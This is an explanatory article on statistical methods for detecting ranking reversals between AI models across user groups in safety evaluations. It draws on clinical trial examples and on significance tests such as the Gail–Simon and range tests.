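# Qualitative interaction in AI safety evaluation: when model rankings reverse across user groups

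## What is a ranking reversal, and how can an aggregate score hide it?

A ranking reversal occurs when one AI model is safer than another for some users and less safe for others. Statisticians call this pattern a qualitative interaction, or a crossover interaction. They worked out the idea for clinical trials, where doctors need to know whether a drug that helps patients on average harms some of them. Language models raise the same concern because testers often compare them by a single score averaged over the whole test. One model can have a better average than another and still be less safe than the other for a minority of users.

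To evaluate a language model's safety, testers give it a set of prompts, and a judge grades each response as safe or unsafe. Some prompts are plainly harmful requests, and others are jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk the model out of its restrictions. The judge may be a person or, more cheaply, another language model (an LLM judge). The model's unsafe rate is the share of its responses graded unsafe, so a lower rate is safer. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes such an evaluation of two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, across five categories of harm and ten languages. A third model served as the judge, and human annotators checked its work.

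Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, ran a much larger test, with 3,150 jailbreak prompts in ten languages, 61 model configurations (a model with particular sampling settings), and ten responses to every prompt. They used GPT-5.2 as a judge to score each response from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (a safe refusal), then counted 4 and 5 as safe and 1 to 3 as unsafe. Most safety scores use a yes/no outcome like this.

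### The model difference and the two kinds of interaction

Suppose that testers sort users into groups before any scoring, by age, language or vulnerability. Write p_A,g for the unsafe rate of model A in user group g, and p_B,g for the unsafe rate of model B in the same group. The model difference in that group is

d_g = p_A,g − p_B,g

A negative d_g means that model A is safer for group g, and a positive d_g means that model B is. If d_g varies in size across groups but keeps the same sign, the interaction is quantitative, meaning that the same model is safer for every group but by different amounts. If d_g is negative for one group and positive for another, the interaction is qualitative, and the models' ranking reverses between those groups.

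Richard Peto introduced this pair of terms in 1982, in a chapter on the statistics of cancer trials. A big enough trial will find statistically significant variation in almost any treatment's effect, much of it of no medical interest. According to Boos, Brownie and Zhang's *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction* (1996), Peto wanted to single out the variation that should change what a doctor prescribes. In 1985, Gail and Simon used the terms "crossover" and "non-crossover" instead, and published the significance test for qualitative interaction that later statisticians built on. They considered non-crossover interactions usually less important in the clinic. If one treatment is better for everybody, the choice of treatment is the same however much the benefit varies.

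Quantitative interaction can still be harmful. Boos and colleagues describe a hypothetical trial with ten subgroups in which the treatment helps five and does nothing for the other five. The effect never reverses direction, yet half the patients take a drug for no benefit. Authors also differ on how to classify such a case. White and Elbourne (2005), in *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, call an interaction qualitative when a treatment helps one subgroup and is "ineffective or harmful" in another, so a zero effect would qualify. Gail and Simon required effects in opposite directions. Only their definition corresponds to a change of ranking, since two models that tie in one group have not swapped places there.

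### How the average conceals it

The figures in this example are invented. Model A gives unsafe replies to adults 4% of the time and to teenagers 12% of the time, while model B's rate is 6% for both groups. A's rate minus B's is therefore −2 percentage points for adults and +6 for teenagers. The interaction is qualitative because the difference changes sign.

If teenagers account for 10% of the replies, A's aggregate score is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 12% = 4.8%, and B's is 6.0%. A looks safer by 1.2 percentage points, and someone who sees only the aggregate scores can't tell that A's unsafe rate for teenagers is double B's.

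Of 10,000 replies, adults receive 9,000 and teenagers receive 1,000. An operator who replaces B with A cuts the unsafe replies to adults from 540 to 360 but raises the unsafe replies to teenagers from 60 to 120. The total falls from 600 to 480. The aggregate correctly measures total unsafe replies, and an operator who cares only about that total should choose A, but a school serving teenagers should not.

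The general rule takes two lines. Let w_g be the share of group g in the mix, with the shares adding up to 1. Each model's aggregate score is the weighted average of its rates in the groups, Σ w_g p_A,g for A and Σ w_g p_B,g for B. Subtract one from the other and the aggregate difference D is

D = Σ w_g d_g

The aggregate difference, D, is the average of the model differences in each group, weighted by the group's share of the mix. In the invented example, where w is the share of teenagers, D = (1 − w)(−2) + w(6) = −2 + 8w. D is zero when w is 25%. Below that share A has the better aggregate score, and above it B does, even though neither model has changed.

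| Share of teenagers | Unsafe rate, model A | Unsafe rate, model B | Aggregate difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% | 6.0% | −2.0 |
| 10% | 4.8% | 6.0% | −1.2 |
| 25% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0 |
| 40% | 7.2% | 6.0% | +1.2 |

A weighted average cannot fall outside the range of the numbers that go into it. If model A is safer than model B in every group, A therefore has the lower aggregate score under every possible mix of users. A quantitative interaction means that the mix can change the size of A's lead, but it cannot put B ahead. If A is safer in one group and B is safer in another, some mixes favour A and others favour B. The overall ranking of two models therefore depends on the mix of users exactly when there is a qualitative interaction.

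The formula also shows that a small group can have little effect on an average. If teenagers make up 1% of the mix and model A fails on every one of their prompts, A's aggregate score is 0.99 × 4% + 0.01 × 100%, or just under 5%, and A still beats B.

An operator who can tell the groups apart can send adults to A and teenagers to B, which gives an aggregate unsafe rate of 4.2% at the original 10% share, lower than either model achieves alone. A similar approach already exists for preference rankings. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) objected that averaging across users and prompts obscures how model performance varies with both. They trained a language model to predict, from the text of a prompt, which models people would prefer for it. This produces a separate leaderboard for each prompt, which an operator can use to route queries. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards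 Are Misleading* (2026) similarly proposes a small portfolio of models in place of one winner. It argues that a single global ranking can mislead even without the injected or strategic votes that worried earlier critics, because groups of voters want opposite things. Both papers study what people like rather than what is safe for them, but the arithmetic of averaging is the same.

### Whose mix?

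Whoever assembles a benchmark sets its weights. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, every language has the same number of prompts, so Javanese counts for as much as English. This is sensible for comparing languages, but it would match almost no product's traffic. More often, the mismatch is that a group has too few prompts or none. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) notes a persistent gap between the languages that multilingual safety research covers and the languages in which people use deployed models. A group with no prompts has a weight of zero, so a model's score stays the same however badly it treats that group.

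In *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, Binette and Reiter (2024) trace much of the trouble to evaluators who never state what they are estimating. As a remedy, they borrow the estimand from international guidelines for clinical trials. An estimand is an exact description of the target quantity, including the population it refers to. One of their examples shows a ranking reversal in real results from a benchmark that tests whether models follow formatting instructions. Llama 2 7B succeeded on 88% of the easy questions and 36% of the hard ones, while Mistral 7B Instruct succeeded on 80% and 45%. Llama leads by 8 points on easy questions and trails by 9 on hard ones, so by the weighting formula the overall ranking flips when hard questions exceed 8/17, or about 47%, of the mix. A benchmark author could therefore change the winner unintentionally by writing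 a few more hard questions. With 40% hard questions, Llama wins by 67.2% to 66.0%, but with 50%, Mistral wins by 62.5% to 62.0%.

(Binette and Reiter use the phrase "rank reversal" for something else, an evaluation that picks the wrong one of two models. The two senses meet when the benchmark's mix and the mix in use lie on opposite sides of the break-even point.)

Even when the weights come from real usage, an overall ranking can mislead users whose needs differ from the average. *Who Defines "Best"?*, a 2026 analysis of a dataset of user votes, compared the overall ranking of models with the ranking inside each category of task. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. *Who Defines "Best"?* attributes their wins to precision with structured data, and observes that prompts requiring such precision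 are rare in a dataset full of lighter queries. The overall list would therefore serve a data analyst badly, even if its weights matched the average user's habits exactly. The rates for each group are worth publishing because people need them to recompute the ranking with their own weights. In *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, a review of the statistics of heterogeneous data, Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) likewise ask evaluators to consider the target group alongside the overall benchmark score.

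### Patterns that resemble a reversal

In the pure form of Simpson's paradox, two models rank the same way in every user group but the opposite way in the pooled score, which requires the models to face different mixes of users. People often use the name more loosely for any conflict between an average and its parts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that A is unsafe in 4% of replies to adults and B in 5%, and that the rates for teenagers are 12% and 13%. A is safer by one percentage point in both groups. But suppose also that teenagers were 80% of the people who tried A and 20% of those who tried B. A's pooled rate is then 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 12% = 10.4%, and B's is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 13% = 6.6%. A looks much less safe than B because more of its users were teenagers, the group for which both models are less safe.

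When the mixes differ, the pooled difference has two components:

D = Σ w_B,g d_g + Σ (w_A,g − w_B,g) p_A,g

Here w_A,g and w_B,g are the shares of group g among the people who used A and B. The first sum compares the models fairly, by applying B's mix of groups to both, and equals −1 point. The second sum comes entirely from the difference in mixes and adds 4.8 points, which gives the observed gap of +3.8. If both models have the same mix of users, the second sum is zero. In that case, if the difference between the models has the same sign in every group, D has that sign too.

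The textbook cases have this structure. In the university admissions example from *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), Department A admits a smaller fraction of applicants than Department B overall, but a larger fraction within each applicant group (science and engineering, and humanities), because the two departments attract different mixes of applicants. In the drug example from *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), a medicine looks beneficial in the pooled data but is harmful to both young and old people, because age affects both who takes the medicine and who recovers.

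For AI models, Simpson's paradox is mainly a risk in data from live use. If one model runs inside a homework app and another inside an office suite, they may receive different mixes of prompts, which can distort a comparison of their incident rates. A benchmark that gives both models identical prompts avoids this problem as long as every reply is counted. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examines a related mismatch between pooled and item-by-item results. It shows that plain accuracy avoids the mismatch because every item counts equally, but precision does not because its denominator depends on the model's own outputs. An unsafe rate over all prompts behaves like accuracy, but if testers drop the replies they cannot grade, the two models may be scored on different mixes of prompts.

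A qualitative interaction can look much like Simpson's paradox, as an experiment in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) shows. Three small language models were trained to avoid gender bias and then tested for bias on nine attributes, using multiple-choice questions. Half the questions gave enough information to answer, and half were ambiguous, so the right answer was "unknown". Overall results improved on most attributes, but on the ambiguous questions alone, accuracy for physical appearance fell significantly in all three models. The models answered the same questions before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the result, as it could in Simpson's paradox. Where accuracy rose on one kind of question and fell on the other, the interaction between training and question type was qualitative, and the larger change determined whether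 the average rose or fell.

Readers can also mistake a crossover for a ranking reversal if they compare languages within each model instead of models within each language. Zhang and colleagues found that Grok models were less safe in English than in Bengali, with unsafe rates of 22.0% and 12.3%, whereas Claude and GPT models tended to be safer in English. The effect of language has opposite signs in different model families, which is a crossover but not a ranking reversal. Grok's rate in its safest language was still well above the overall rate of every Claude configuration, which ranged from 2.3% to 4.4%, so these figures give no sign that Grok and Claude change places.

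The ranking of user groups can reverse between models even when the ranking of models is the same in every group. In a hypothetical example, 20% of model A's English replies and 12% of its Bengali replies are unsafe, compared with 3% and 5% for model B. English is the less safe language for A and the safer one for B, but B is safer than A in both languages, by 17 percentage points in English and 7 in Bengali. The earlier example of adults and teenagers shows the converse. The ranking of models reverses between the two groups, but the ranking of groups does not reverse between models, because teenagers fare worse than adults with A and the same as adults with B.

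Whether to compare models within a user group or user groups within a model depends on what someone can choose. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, separate primary factors, such as treatments, which could have been different for the same person, from intrinsic factors, such as sex, which help define who the person is. They cite a study in which heavy coffee drinking was associated with a lower risk of Parkinson's disease in men but not in women. Reporting the effect of coffee for each sex makes sense. The same data could be used to report the "effect" of sex at each level of coffee drinking, but in their view that makes no biological sense. In a safety evaluation, an operator or a user can change the model but not the user group, so the comparison that matters is between models within a group. For the same reason, a group's high risk does not by itself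 indicate a reversal. Bi and colleagues note that in medicine, high-risk patients need not respond differently to treatment. In the Simpson example, teenagers faced nearly three times the adults' risk whichever model they used, but A was still better for them.

Many apparent reversals are noise around a near tie. A ranking doesn't show the size of the gaps, so small random variations can make two nearly equal models swap ranks. Suppose that A's true unsafe rate is 5% and B's is 6% in each of two user groups, so there is no interaction, and that testers collect 200 replies per model in each group. The standard error of the observed difference, its typical distance from the truth, is about 2.3 points, more than twice the true gap. B will appear safer than A in any one group roughly three times in ten. The two groups will rank the models in opposite orders in more than a third of repetitions.

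Anyone who reads category leaderboards should keep such figures in mind. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) ranks ten models separately for coding, creative writing and other kinds of prompt, with a 95% confidence interval for each rank. If a model moves from fifth to seventh place and both intervals run from third to ninth, the change could easily be noise. White and Elbourne repeat the long-standing advice that a trial's overall result is usually a better guide to the direction of an effect in a subgroup than the subgroup's own apparent result. If we always followed that advice, we would recommend model A to the teenagers in the invented example. But the advice is meant for small samples, and it applies less as evidence from the group itself accumulates.

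### Does the choice of scale matter?

Testers can compare two unsafe rates by subtracting them (the risk difference), dividing one by the other (the risk ratio), or dividing the odds, p/(1 − p), of one by the odds of the other (the odds ratio). For yes/no outcomes, the same model is always safer by all three measures. If p_A is smaller than p_B, the difference is below 0 and the risk ratio is below 1. The odds ratio is also below 1, because odds rise with probability. The choice of measure therefore doesn't affect the sign of d_g or whether there is a qualitative interaction.

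Quantitative interaction, by contrast, can depend on the effect measure. Suppose A is unsafe in 2% of replies to adults and 6% of replies to teenagers, and B in 4% and 12%. The risk ratio is one half in both groups, so there is no interaction on that measure. The risk difference is −2 points for adults and −6 for teenagers, which is a sizeable interaction. White and Elbourne show the same effect in a trial of ultrasound scans for infants with suspected hip problems. Among infants about whom doctors had strong suspicions, the scans reduced the share who went on to any hip treatment from 97% to 68%. Among those with moderate suspicions, the share fell from 32% to 28%. The two groups did not differ significantly on the risk ratio (P = 0.14), but they differed strongly on the risk difference and the odds ratio (P < 0.001 for both). All of these measures favoured ultrasound in both groups. White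 and Elbourne state that changing the effect measure can usually remove a quantitative interaction but can never remove a qualitative one. For the same reason, Berrington de González and Cox remark that one could call qualitative interaction the only "essential" kind, though they warn that taking this literally would mean overlooking interesting quantitative interactions.

The guarantee fails for graded ratings. Suppose a judge rates the harm in each reply from 1 (none) to 7 (severe). Among teenagers, model A gets a 3 on every reply, while model B gets a 2 on 80% of its replies and a 6 on the other 20%. The mean is 3.0 for A and 2.8 for B, so B looks safer. A tester then decides that a 6 is much more than three times as bad as a 2, and recodes every 6 as a 10. The ratings keep their order and the judge's assessments haven't changed, but B's mean rises to 3.6, so A looks safer. If B looks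 safer among adults under both codings, the recoding has created a ranking reversal between the two groups.

The flip is possible because the two distributions cross. B has fewer replies than A rated 3 or worse, but more rated 4 or worse. Berrington de González and Cox treat this kind of crossing as a form of interaction in itself, since no rescaling can turn one distribution into a shifted copy of the other. When the distributions do not cross, every recoding that keeps the order of the ratings also keeps the sign of the difference in means. Dividing the scale into safe and unsafe makes the effect measures agree again, but which model looks safer then depends on the cut-off. In this example, if ratings of 3 or worse count as unsafe, A's unsafe rate is 100% and B's is 20%. If only ratings of 4 or worse count, A's rate is zero, which is lower than B's.

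Time-to-event data raise a similar difficulty, because survival times can reasonably be summarised in more than one way. Koti's *Model-Free Tests for Hypotheses of No Quantitative and No Qualitative Interactions* defines interaction by median survival, while most cancer trials compare hazards, the rates at which patients die or get worse. Median survival and hazards can favour different treatments.

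### A reversal in lung cancer treatment

*Gefitinib or Carboplatin–Paclitaxel in Pulmonary Adenocarcinoma* (Mok, Wu and colleagues, 2009) reports one of medicine's clearest qualitative interactions. The trial, the Iressa Pan-Asia Study (IPASS), randomly assigned 1,217 patients in East Asia to either gefitinib, a pill that blocks a growth-signalling protein called EGFR, or standard chemotherapy. All had advanced adenocarcinoma of the lung and had smoked little or never. The main outcome was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grew or the patient died. The hazard ratio compares the rate of these events under the two treatments, and a value below 1 favours gefitinib.

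Across all patients the hazard ratio was 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.85), which clearly favoured gefitinib. The researchers had also planned to look at whether the tumour carried an EGFR mutation, which they could determine for 437 patients. In the 261 with a mutation, the hazard ratio was 0.48 (0.36 to 0.64). In the 176 without one, it was 2.85 (2.05 to 3.98), meaning that these patients got worse almost three times as fast on gefitinib. The two intervals lie on opposite sides of 1, and the test for interaction gave P < 0.001.

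There was some sign of this reversal in the survival curves for the whole trial. Chemotherapy was ahead for about the first six months and gefitinib afterwards, and median progression-free survival was almost identical (5.7 months with gefitinib and 5.8 with chemotherapy). Mok and colleagues attribute the crossing to the mixture of patients, since those without the mutation did badly on gefitinib early on and those with it did well for a long time. The curves did not cross within either group.

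The ranking also reversed on the share of patients whose tumours shrank. Among patients with the mutation, this response rate was 71.2% on gefitinib and 47.3% on chemotherapy. Among those without it, the rate was 1.1% on gefitinib and 23.5% on chemotherapy. The weighting formula applies directly to this yes/no outcome. Gefitinib leads by 23.9 points in one group and trails by 22.4 in the other, so it has the higher overall response rate only if more than about 48% of patients have the mutation. In this trial, 59.7% of the tumours with a known result had it, because the researchers had deliberately recruited patients likely to have it. In two other gefitinib trials, with unselected patients, the figures were 12.1% and 14.8%. If the response rates within the groups carried over to such a population, chemotherapy would have the higher overall rate by around 16 points.

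The trial showed a reversal on these outcomes but did not establish one for overall survival. An early analysis put the hazard ratio for death at 0.78 in patients with the mutation and 1.38 in those without. This is the same pattern but weaker, and both confidence intervals included 1. The analysis included only 81 deaths among patients with the mutation and 94 among those without. About 40% of the chemotherapy group also took a drug of gefitinib's type after their assigned treatment ended, which makes it harder to compare survival between the treatments.

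Qualitative interactions like this one are relatively rare, according to Berrington de González and Cox. They give an example from a large British study of women's health, in which a type of hormone replacement therapy was associated with a higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight (relative risk 1.54) and a lower risk in obese women (0.67). The trait that mattered in the lung cancer trial was harder to measure than body mass index, and grouping patients by more obvious traits did not reveal the reversal. Mok and colleagues also compared the treatments by age, sex, smoking history, stage of disease and general fitness, and gefitinib was ahead in every one of those subgroups.

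## How is a reversal tested statistically?

In the lung cancer trial, the results for the two patient groups were so far apart that any reasonable test would have detected the reversal. Evidence from safety evaluations is usually weaker. A tester who observes a difference between two models' scores of −2 points for one user group and +6 for another has to judge whether the true differences also have opposite signs, or whether one of the observed differences has the wrong sign by chance.

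### What the ordinary interaction test asks

The usual test of interaction answers a different question. White and Elbourne give its null hypothesis as an effect that is equal across subgroups. For q user groups, that means d_1 = d_2 = … = d_q. The tester averages the observed differences, weighting each by 1/s_g², where s_g is the standard error of the difference in group g. With d̄ for this average, the test statistic is

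T = Σ (d_g − d̄)² / s_g²

If the true differences are equal, T follows a chi-squared distribution with q − 1 degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of q − 1 squared independent standard normal variables. A value of T in the upper tail of that distribution is evidence that the true differences vary, but they can vary without changing sign.

In the earlier example of a quantitative interaction, the model difference was −2 points for adults and −6 for teenagers. With the same unsafe rates and 5,000 replies per model in each group, those two differences are about six standard errors apart. The ordinary test would reject the hypothesis that they are equal, with a p-value far below one in a million, even though A is safer in both groups.

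A trial of cooling during brain surgery is a harder case, because the observed effects had opposite signs in men and women. Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles (2009), in *Detecting Qualitative Interaction*, reanalysed its results for about 1,000 patients with a burst aneurysm. Among men, 69% of cooled patients had a good outcome, against 57% of those kept at normal temperature. Among women, the figures were 64% and 66%. The ordinary interaction test gave p = 0.03, mostly because of the men's gain. This is evidence that the effect of cooling differs by sex, but not that cooling harms women. The women's difference of about 2 points is well within sampling error, and the standard tests for qualitative interaction gave p-values above 0.2.

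### The null hypothesis of no reversal

A test for a reversal needs a null hypothesis about signs:

H₀: d_g ≥ 0 for every group g, or d_g ≤ 0 for every group g

With two groups, one can plot d_1 on the horizontal axis and d_2 on the vertical. The null hypothesis covers the upper-right and lower-left quadrants, including the axes, and a reversal is any point inside the other two quadrants.

Zhao, Small and Su (2017), in *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative*, treat H₀ as the union of two one-sided hypotheses, "all at least zero" and "all at most zero". To claim a reversal, a tester has to reject both. Each test can use the 5% level with no correction for running two, because if there is no reversal, at least one of the hypotheses is true, and the tester will wrongly reject that one at most 5% of the time.

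Ties belong to the null hypothesis, both to match the definition of a ranking reversal and for a practical reason. *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions* (Hudson and Shojaie, 2020) considers the claim that an effect is present in one group and exactly absent in another. On the plot, the points that satisfy this claim lie on the axes and have no area, so an estimate practically never falls on them. A likelihood ratio test of the claim can never reject its null hypothesis, however large the sample.

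### The Gail–Simon test

Gail and Simon's test requires only a short calculation. They derived it by comparing how well the data fit with and without the restriction in H₀.

1. In each user group, divide the observed model difference by its standard error to get z_g = d_g / s_g.
2. Add up z_g² over the groups where d_g is positive, and call the sum Q_pos. Add up z_g² over the groups where d_g is negative, and call the sum Q_neg.
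3. Take the smaller of the two sums, Q.
4. Reject H₀ if Q is larger than the critical value. At the 5% level this is 2.71 for two groups, 4.23 for three and 5.43 for four.

Hudson and Shojaie describe the statistic as a distance from the data to the nearest point at which H₀ holds. Moving either all the positive differences or all the negative differences to zero would remove an observed reversal. Measured in squared standard errors, the first change is a distance of Q_pos and the second is a distance of Q_neg, and Q is the smaller of the two. If all the observed differences have the same sign, one sum is empty, so Q is zero and there is no observed reversal to test.

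SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, the manual for a widely used statistics program, gives the p-value for any number of groups. In the notation used here it is

p = Σ (from h = 1 to q − 1) b(h) × P(χ²_h > Q)

where b(h) is the probability of h heads in q − 1 tosses of a fair coin, and χ²_h is a chi-squared variable with h degrees of freedom. For two groups the formula reduces to half of P(χ²_1 > Q). For three it is half of P(χ²_1 > Q) plus a quarter of P(χ²_2 > Q).

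The coin tosses come from the case under H₀ where a false alarm is most likely. H₀ covers infinitely many true states with different false alarm rates, and a valid test has to allow for the highest. If two models are exactly equal in both of two groups, a false alarm at the 5% level requires one z-score above 1.645 and the other below −1.645, which happens with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.5%. If model A is instead far safer than B in one group and exactly equal to it in the other, the first group's z-score is certain to be large and negative, so a false alarm requires only a z-score above 1.645 in the second group, which has a probability of 5%.

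The same reasoning applies to q groups. When one group has a huge negative difference, Q_neg is so large that Q equals Q_pos. The other q − 1 groups have true differences of zero, so each observed difference has a 50% chance of being positive. If h of them are positive, their squared z-scores add up to a chi-squared variable with h degrees of freedom. Moving any of these true differences below zero would lower the chance of a false alarm by making positive results rarer. Shrinking the huge difference would also lower it, because Q_neg would sometimes be the smaller sum.

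With two groups, the Gail–Simon p-value is the one-sided p-value of the group with the weaker evidence. The critical value of 2.71 is 1.645 squared, so the test detects a reversal only when the two groups' effects point in opposite directions and each is significant in a one-sided 5% test.

### A worked example

In the invented example from earlier, model A has an unsafe rate of 4% for adults and 12% for teenagers, while model B has a rate of 6% for both. If testers collect independent samples of 1,800 adult and 200 teenage conversations for each model and observe exactly these rates, A gives 72 unsafe replies to adults and 24 to teenagers, while B gives 108 and 12. The standard error of the difference between the models' rates in each group is the square root of p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n, where p_A and p_B are the unsafe rates in that group and n is the number of conversations per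 model.

| | All the data | Half the data |
|---|---|---|
| Adults: difference (standard error), in points | −2.0 (0.73) | −2.0 (1.03) |
| Adults: z | −2.76 | −1.95 |
| Teenagers: difference (standard error), in points | +6.0 (2.85) | +6.0 (4.02) |
| Teenagers: z | +2.11 | +1.49 |
| Q_neg and Q_pos | 7.59 and 4.44 | 3.80 and 2.22 |
| Gail–Simon p-value | 0.018 | 0.068 |
| Ordinary interaction p-value | 0.0065 | 0.054 |

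The smaller sum is 4.44, above the critical value of 2.71, so the testers can claim a reversal at the 5% level. They could not claim one with half as many conversations and the same observed rates. In both columns, the p-value depends only on the teenagers' data, so collecting ten times as many adult conversations and no more teenage ones would leave the Gail–Simon p-value at 0.018.

The ordinary test gives smaller p-values here because it checks only whether −2 and +6 differ from each other. They are 8 points apart, with a standard error of 2.9. The Gail–Simon test compares each difference with zero, and the teenagers' result is only 6 points from zero.

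If both models answer the same prompts, their unsafe rates within a group are correlated, so the tester should calculate s_g from the prompt-by-prompt differences. If every user group also gets the same prompts, with only the user description changed, the model differences are correlated between groups. With two groups, the cut-off of 2.71 is still valid because each group has to pass a 5% test on its own. With three or more, the chi-squared formula assumes that the groups are independent.

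### The breast cancer data

Gail and Simon tried their test on data from a trial in which 1,260 women with breast cancer received two chemotherapy drugs, either alone or with tamoxifen, which blocks oestrogen's action on tumours. The trial's investigators had divided the women by age and by the tumour's progesterone receptor level. The outcome was the share of women alive and free of disease after three years.

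| Age and receptor level | Chemotherapy alone | With tamoxifen | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, low | 59.9% | 43.6% | −2.07 |
| 50 or over, low | 52.6% | 63.9% | +1.65 |
| Under 50, high | 65.1% | 69.8% | +0.77 |
| 50 or over, high | 63.9% | 79.0% | +2.76 |

Tamoxifen appeared to help three of the four groups and to harm younger women with low receptor levels. The positive sum is 10.94. The negative sum is smaller, at 4.28, and is below the critical value of 5.43 for four groups, with a p-value of 0.088. Held's *Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon* uses the same four differences to demonstrate a short R function for the test.

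(The treatment labels in this table are the reverse of those printed by Heller and Solari (2023), in *Simultaneous directional inference*. Their version would have tamoxifen harming older women with high receptor levels, the patients in whom a hormone blocker should work best, so it is almost certainly a slip. Exchanging the labels flips every sign and leaves the p-value unchanged.)

The verdict on a reversal can change when analysts use more of the data. Boos and colleagues also list the results as log hazard ratios, which use the timing of every relapse or death instead of only each patient's status at three years. The effect in each of the four groups keeps its sign, but the smaller sum rises to 6.5 and the p-value falls to about 0.03, which is stronger evidence for a reversal.

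Later trials did not settle whether tamoxifen harms some younger women. *Adjuvant therapy for operable breast cancer* (1995), an editorial by Perren, reports that the first international overview of trials found a significant fall in mortality with tamoxifen in women over 50 and with chemotherapy in women under 50. This pattern is consistent with a reversal by age but does not establish one, because a treatment that shows no significant benefit is not necessarily harmful. White and Elbourne's example of a quantitative interaction is a large meta-analysis in which tamoxifen helped both oestrogen-receptor-positive and receptor-negative patients, but helped receptor-positive patients more. More recent pooled analyses have found an effect close to zero in receptor-negative disease.

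*Tamoxifen and chemotherapy for axillary node-negative, estrogen receptor-negative breast cancer* (2001) reports the most direct follow-up, a trial called B-23. Partly because of doubts about giving tamoxifen to receptor-negative patients, investigators randomly assigned 2,008 of them to one of two chemotherapy regimens, with either tamoxifen or a placebo. They found no significant advantage from adding tamoxifen. According to CancerNetwork, James Ingle of the Mayo Clinic pointed out that among premenopausal women whose tumours lacked both kinds of receptor, event-free survival was 88% with chemotherapy and 82% with chemotherapy plus tamoxifen (P = 0.05). This hints at harm in much the same women as in the original data, but it is a borderline result in one subgroup. The evidence for a reversal is weaker than the evidence that tamoxifen benefits some patients greatly and others little or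 not at all.

### The range test

Adding up squared z-scores works well when several groups contribute to each sum. But if only one group goes against the rest, its squared z-score alone must exceed a threshold set for a sum over many groups. Piantadosi and Gail (1993), in *A comparison of the power of two tests for qualitative interactions*, proposed a range test that uses only the largest and smallest z-scores. It rejects H₀ if the largest is above a critical value C and the smallest is below −C.

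The worst case under H₀ is again one huge difference and q − 1 differences of zero. C is therefore the value that the largest of q − 1 standard normal variables exceeds 5% of the time, which is 1.645 for two groups, 1.95 for three and 2.12 for four. The range test and the Gail–Simon test are identical for two groups. For the breast cancer data, where a single group produced the whole negative sum, the range test gives p = 0.057, compared with 0.088 for the Gail–Simon test.

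Piantadosi and Gail found that the range test has more power than the Gail–Simon test when the treatment harms only a few subsets of patients, and less when it harms several. Zhao and colleagues ran simulations with 100 groups, comparing the Gail–Simon test with an interval-based method that, for this purpose, is almost the same as the range test. When one group had a true difference of +4 standard errors, another had −4 and the rest had zero, the interval method detected the reversal in 60% of runs and the Gail–Simon test in 13%. When half the groups had +1 and half had −1, the interval method detected the reversal in about 20% of runs and the Gail–Simon test in 94%.

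These simulations gave every group the same precision, but user groups are rarely the same size. The range test uses only z-scores, and a large difference in a small group produces a modest z-score. Bayman and colleagues compared the range test with the Gail–Simon test in simulated trials with seven centres. The tests performed similarly when the centres were of similar size, but the Gail–Simon test had more power when the sizes differed.

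### Small samples, outliers and margins

The Gail–Simon calculation treats each observed difference as normally distributed with a known standard error. As a result, the published critical values may be wrong in small samples, and the test is sensitive to outliers. As Bayman and colleagues explain, Silvapulle's *Tests Against Qualitative Interaction* (2001) addresses both problems by deriving exact critical values and offering a version of the test that replaces ordinary averages with robust estimates, which give extreme observations less influence.

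Both changes matter more for graded harm ratings than for safe/unsafe outcomes. If testers compare mean ratings in two groups and estimate a common variance from only 10 degrees of freedom, the exact 5% cut-off for Q is about 3.3 instead of 2.7, because a t distribution replaces the normal. A few replies with the maximum harm rating could also greatly shift a small group's mean. Safe/unsafe outcomes have no such outliers, although the normal approximation is poor when a group has only a handful of unsafe replies.

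Confidence intervals have the advantage of showing the size of a reversal. Pan and Wolfe (1997), in *Test for Qualitative Interaction of Clinical-Significance*, extended the problem to detecting a reversal larger than a chosen margin. The tester computes a confidence interval for the difference between the models in each group, and claims a reversal if one interval lies wholly above the margin and another wholly below the negative of the margin. The intervals must be wider when there are more groups. Yu, Suh and Pan provide both this method and the Gail–Simon test in an R package.

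In the worked example, each interval extends 1.95 standard errors either side of the observed difference. The interval runs from −3.4 to −0.6 points for adults and from +0.4 to +11.6 for teenagers. The intervals lie on opposite sides of zero, so the testers can claim a reversal. If they care only about differences of more than one point, they cannot claim one, because both intervals include smaller differences.

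### The Bayes factor test

Bayman and colleagues used a Bayesian model which assumes that the groups' true success rates under each treatment vary around a common mean, so each group's estimate is based partly on data from the others. They used it to calculate the probability of a reversal before and after seeing the data. The Bayes factor is the odds against a reversal after seeing the data divided by the odds against it beforehand. A value well below 1 is evidence for a reversal.

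In the brain surgery trial, the probability that cooling has opposite effects in men and women rose from 16% before the data to 64% after, for a Bayes factor of 0.11. On a common scale this counts as "substantial" evidence of a reversal, whereas the Gail–Simon test had not detected one. But the probability of a reversal large enough to matter to doctors, about 10 percentage points in each direction, was practically zero, and any harm cooling did to women was small.

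The main advantage of the Bayes factor test is its power when groups are unequal in size. In the simulations with seven centres, the treatment was harmful in one centre and equally beneficial in the other six. When the centres had 36 to 40 patients per treatment and the standard tests had at least 80% power, the Bayes factor test did slightly better. In the most unequal design, where one centre had 212 patients per treatment and the other six had 8 each, the Bayes factor test had high power while the standard tests had low power.

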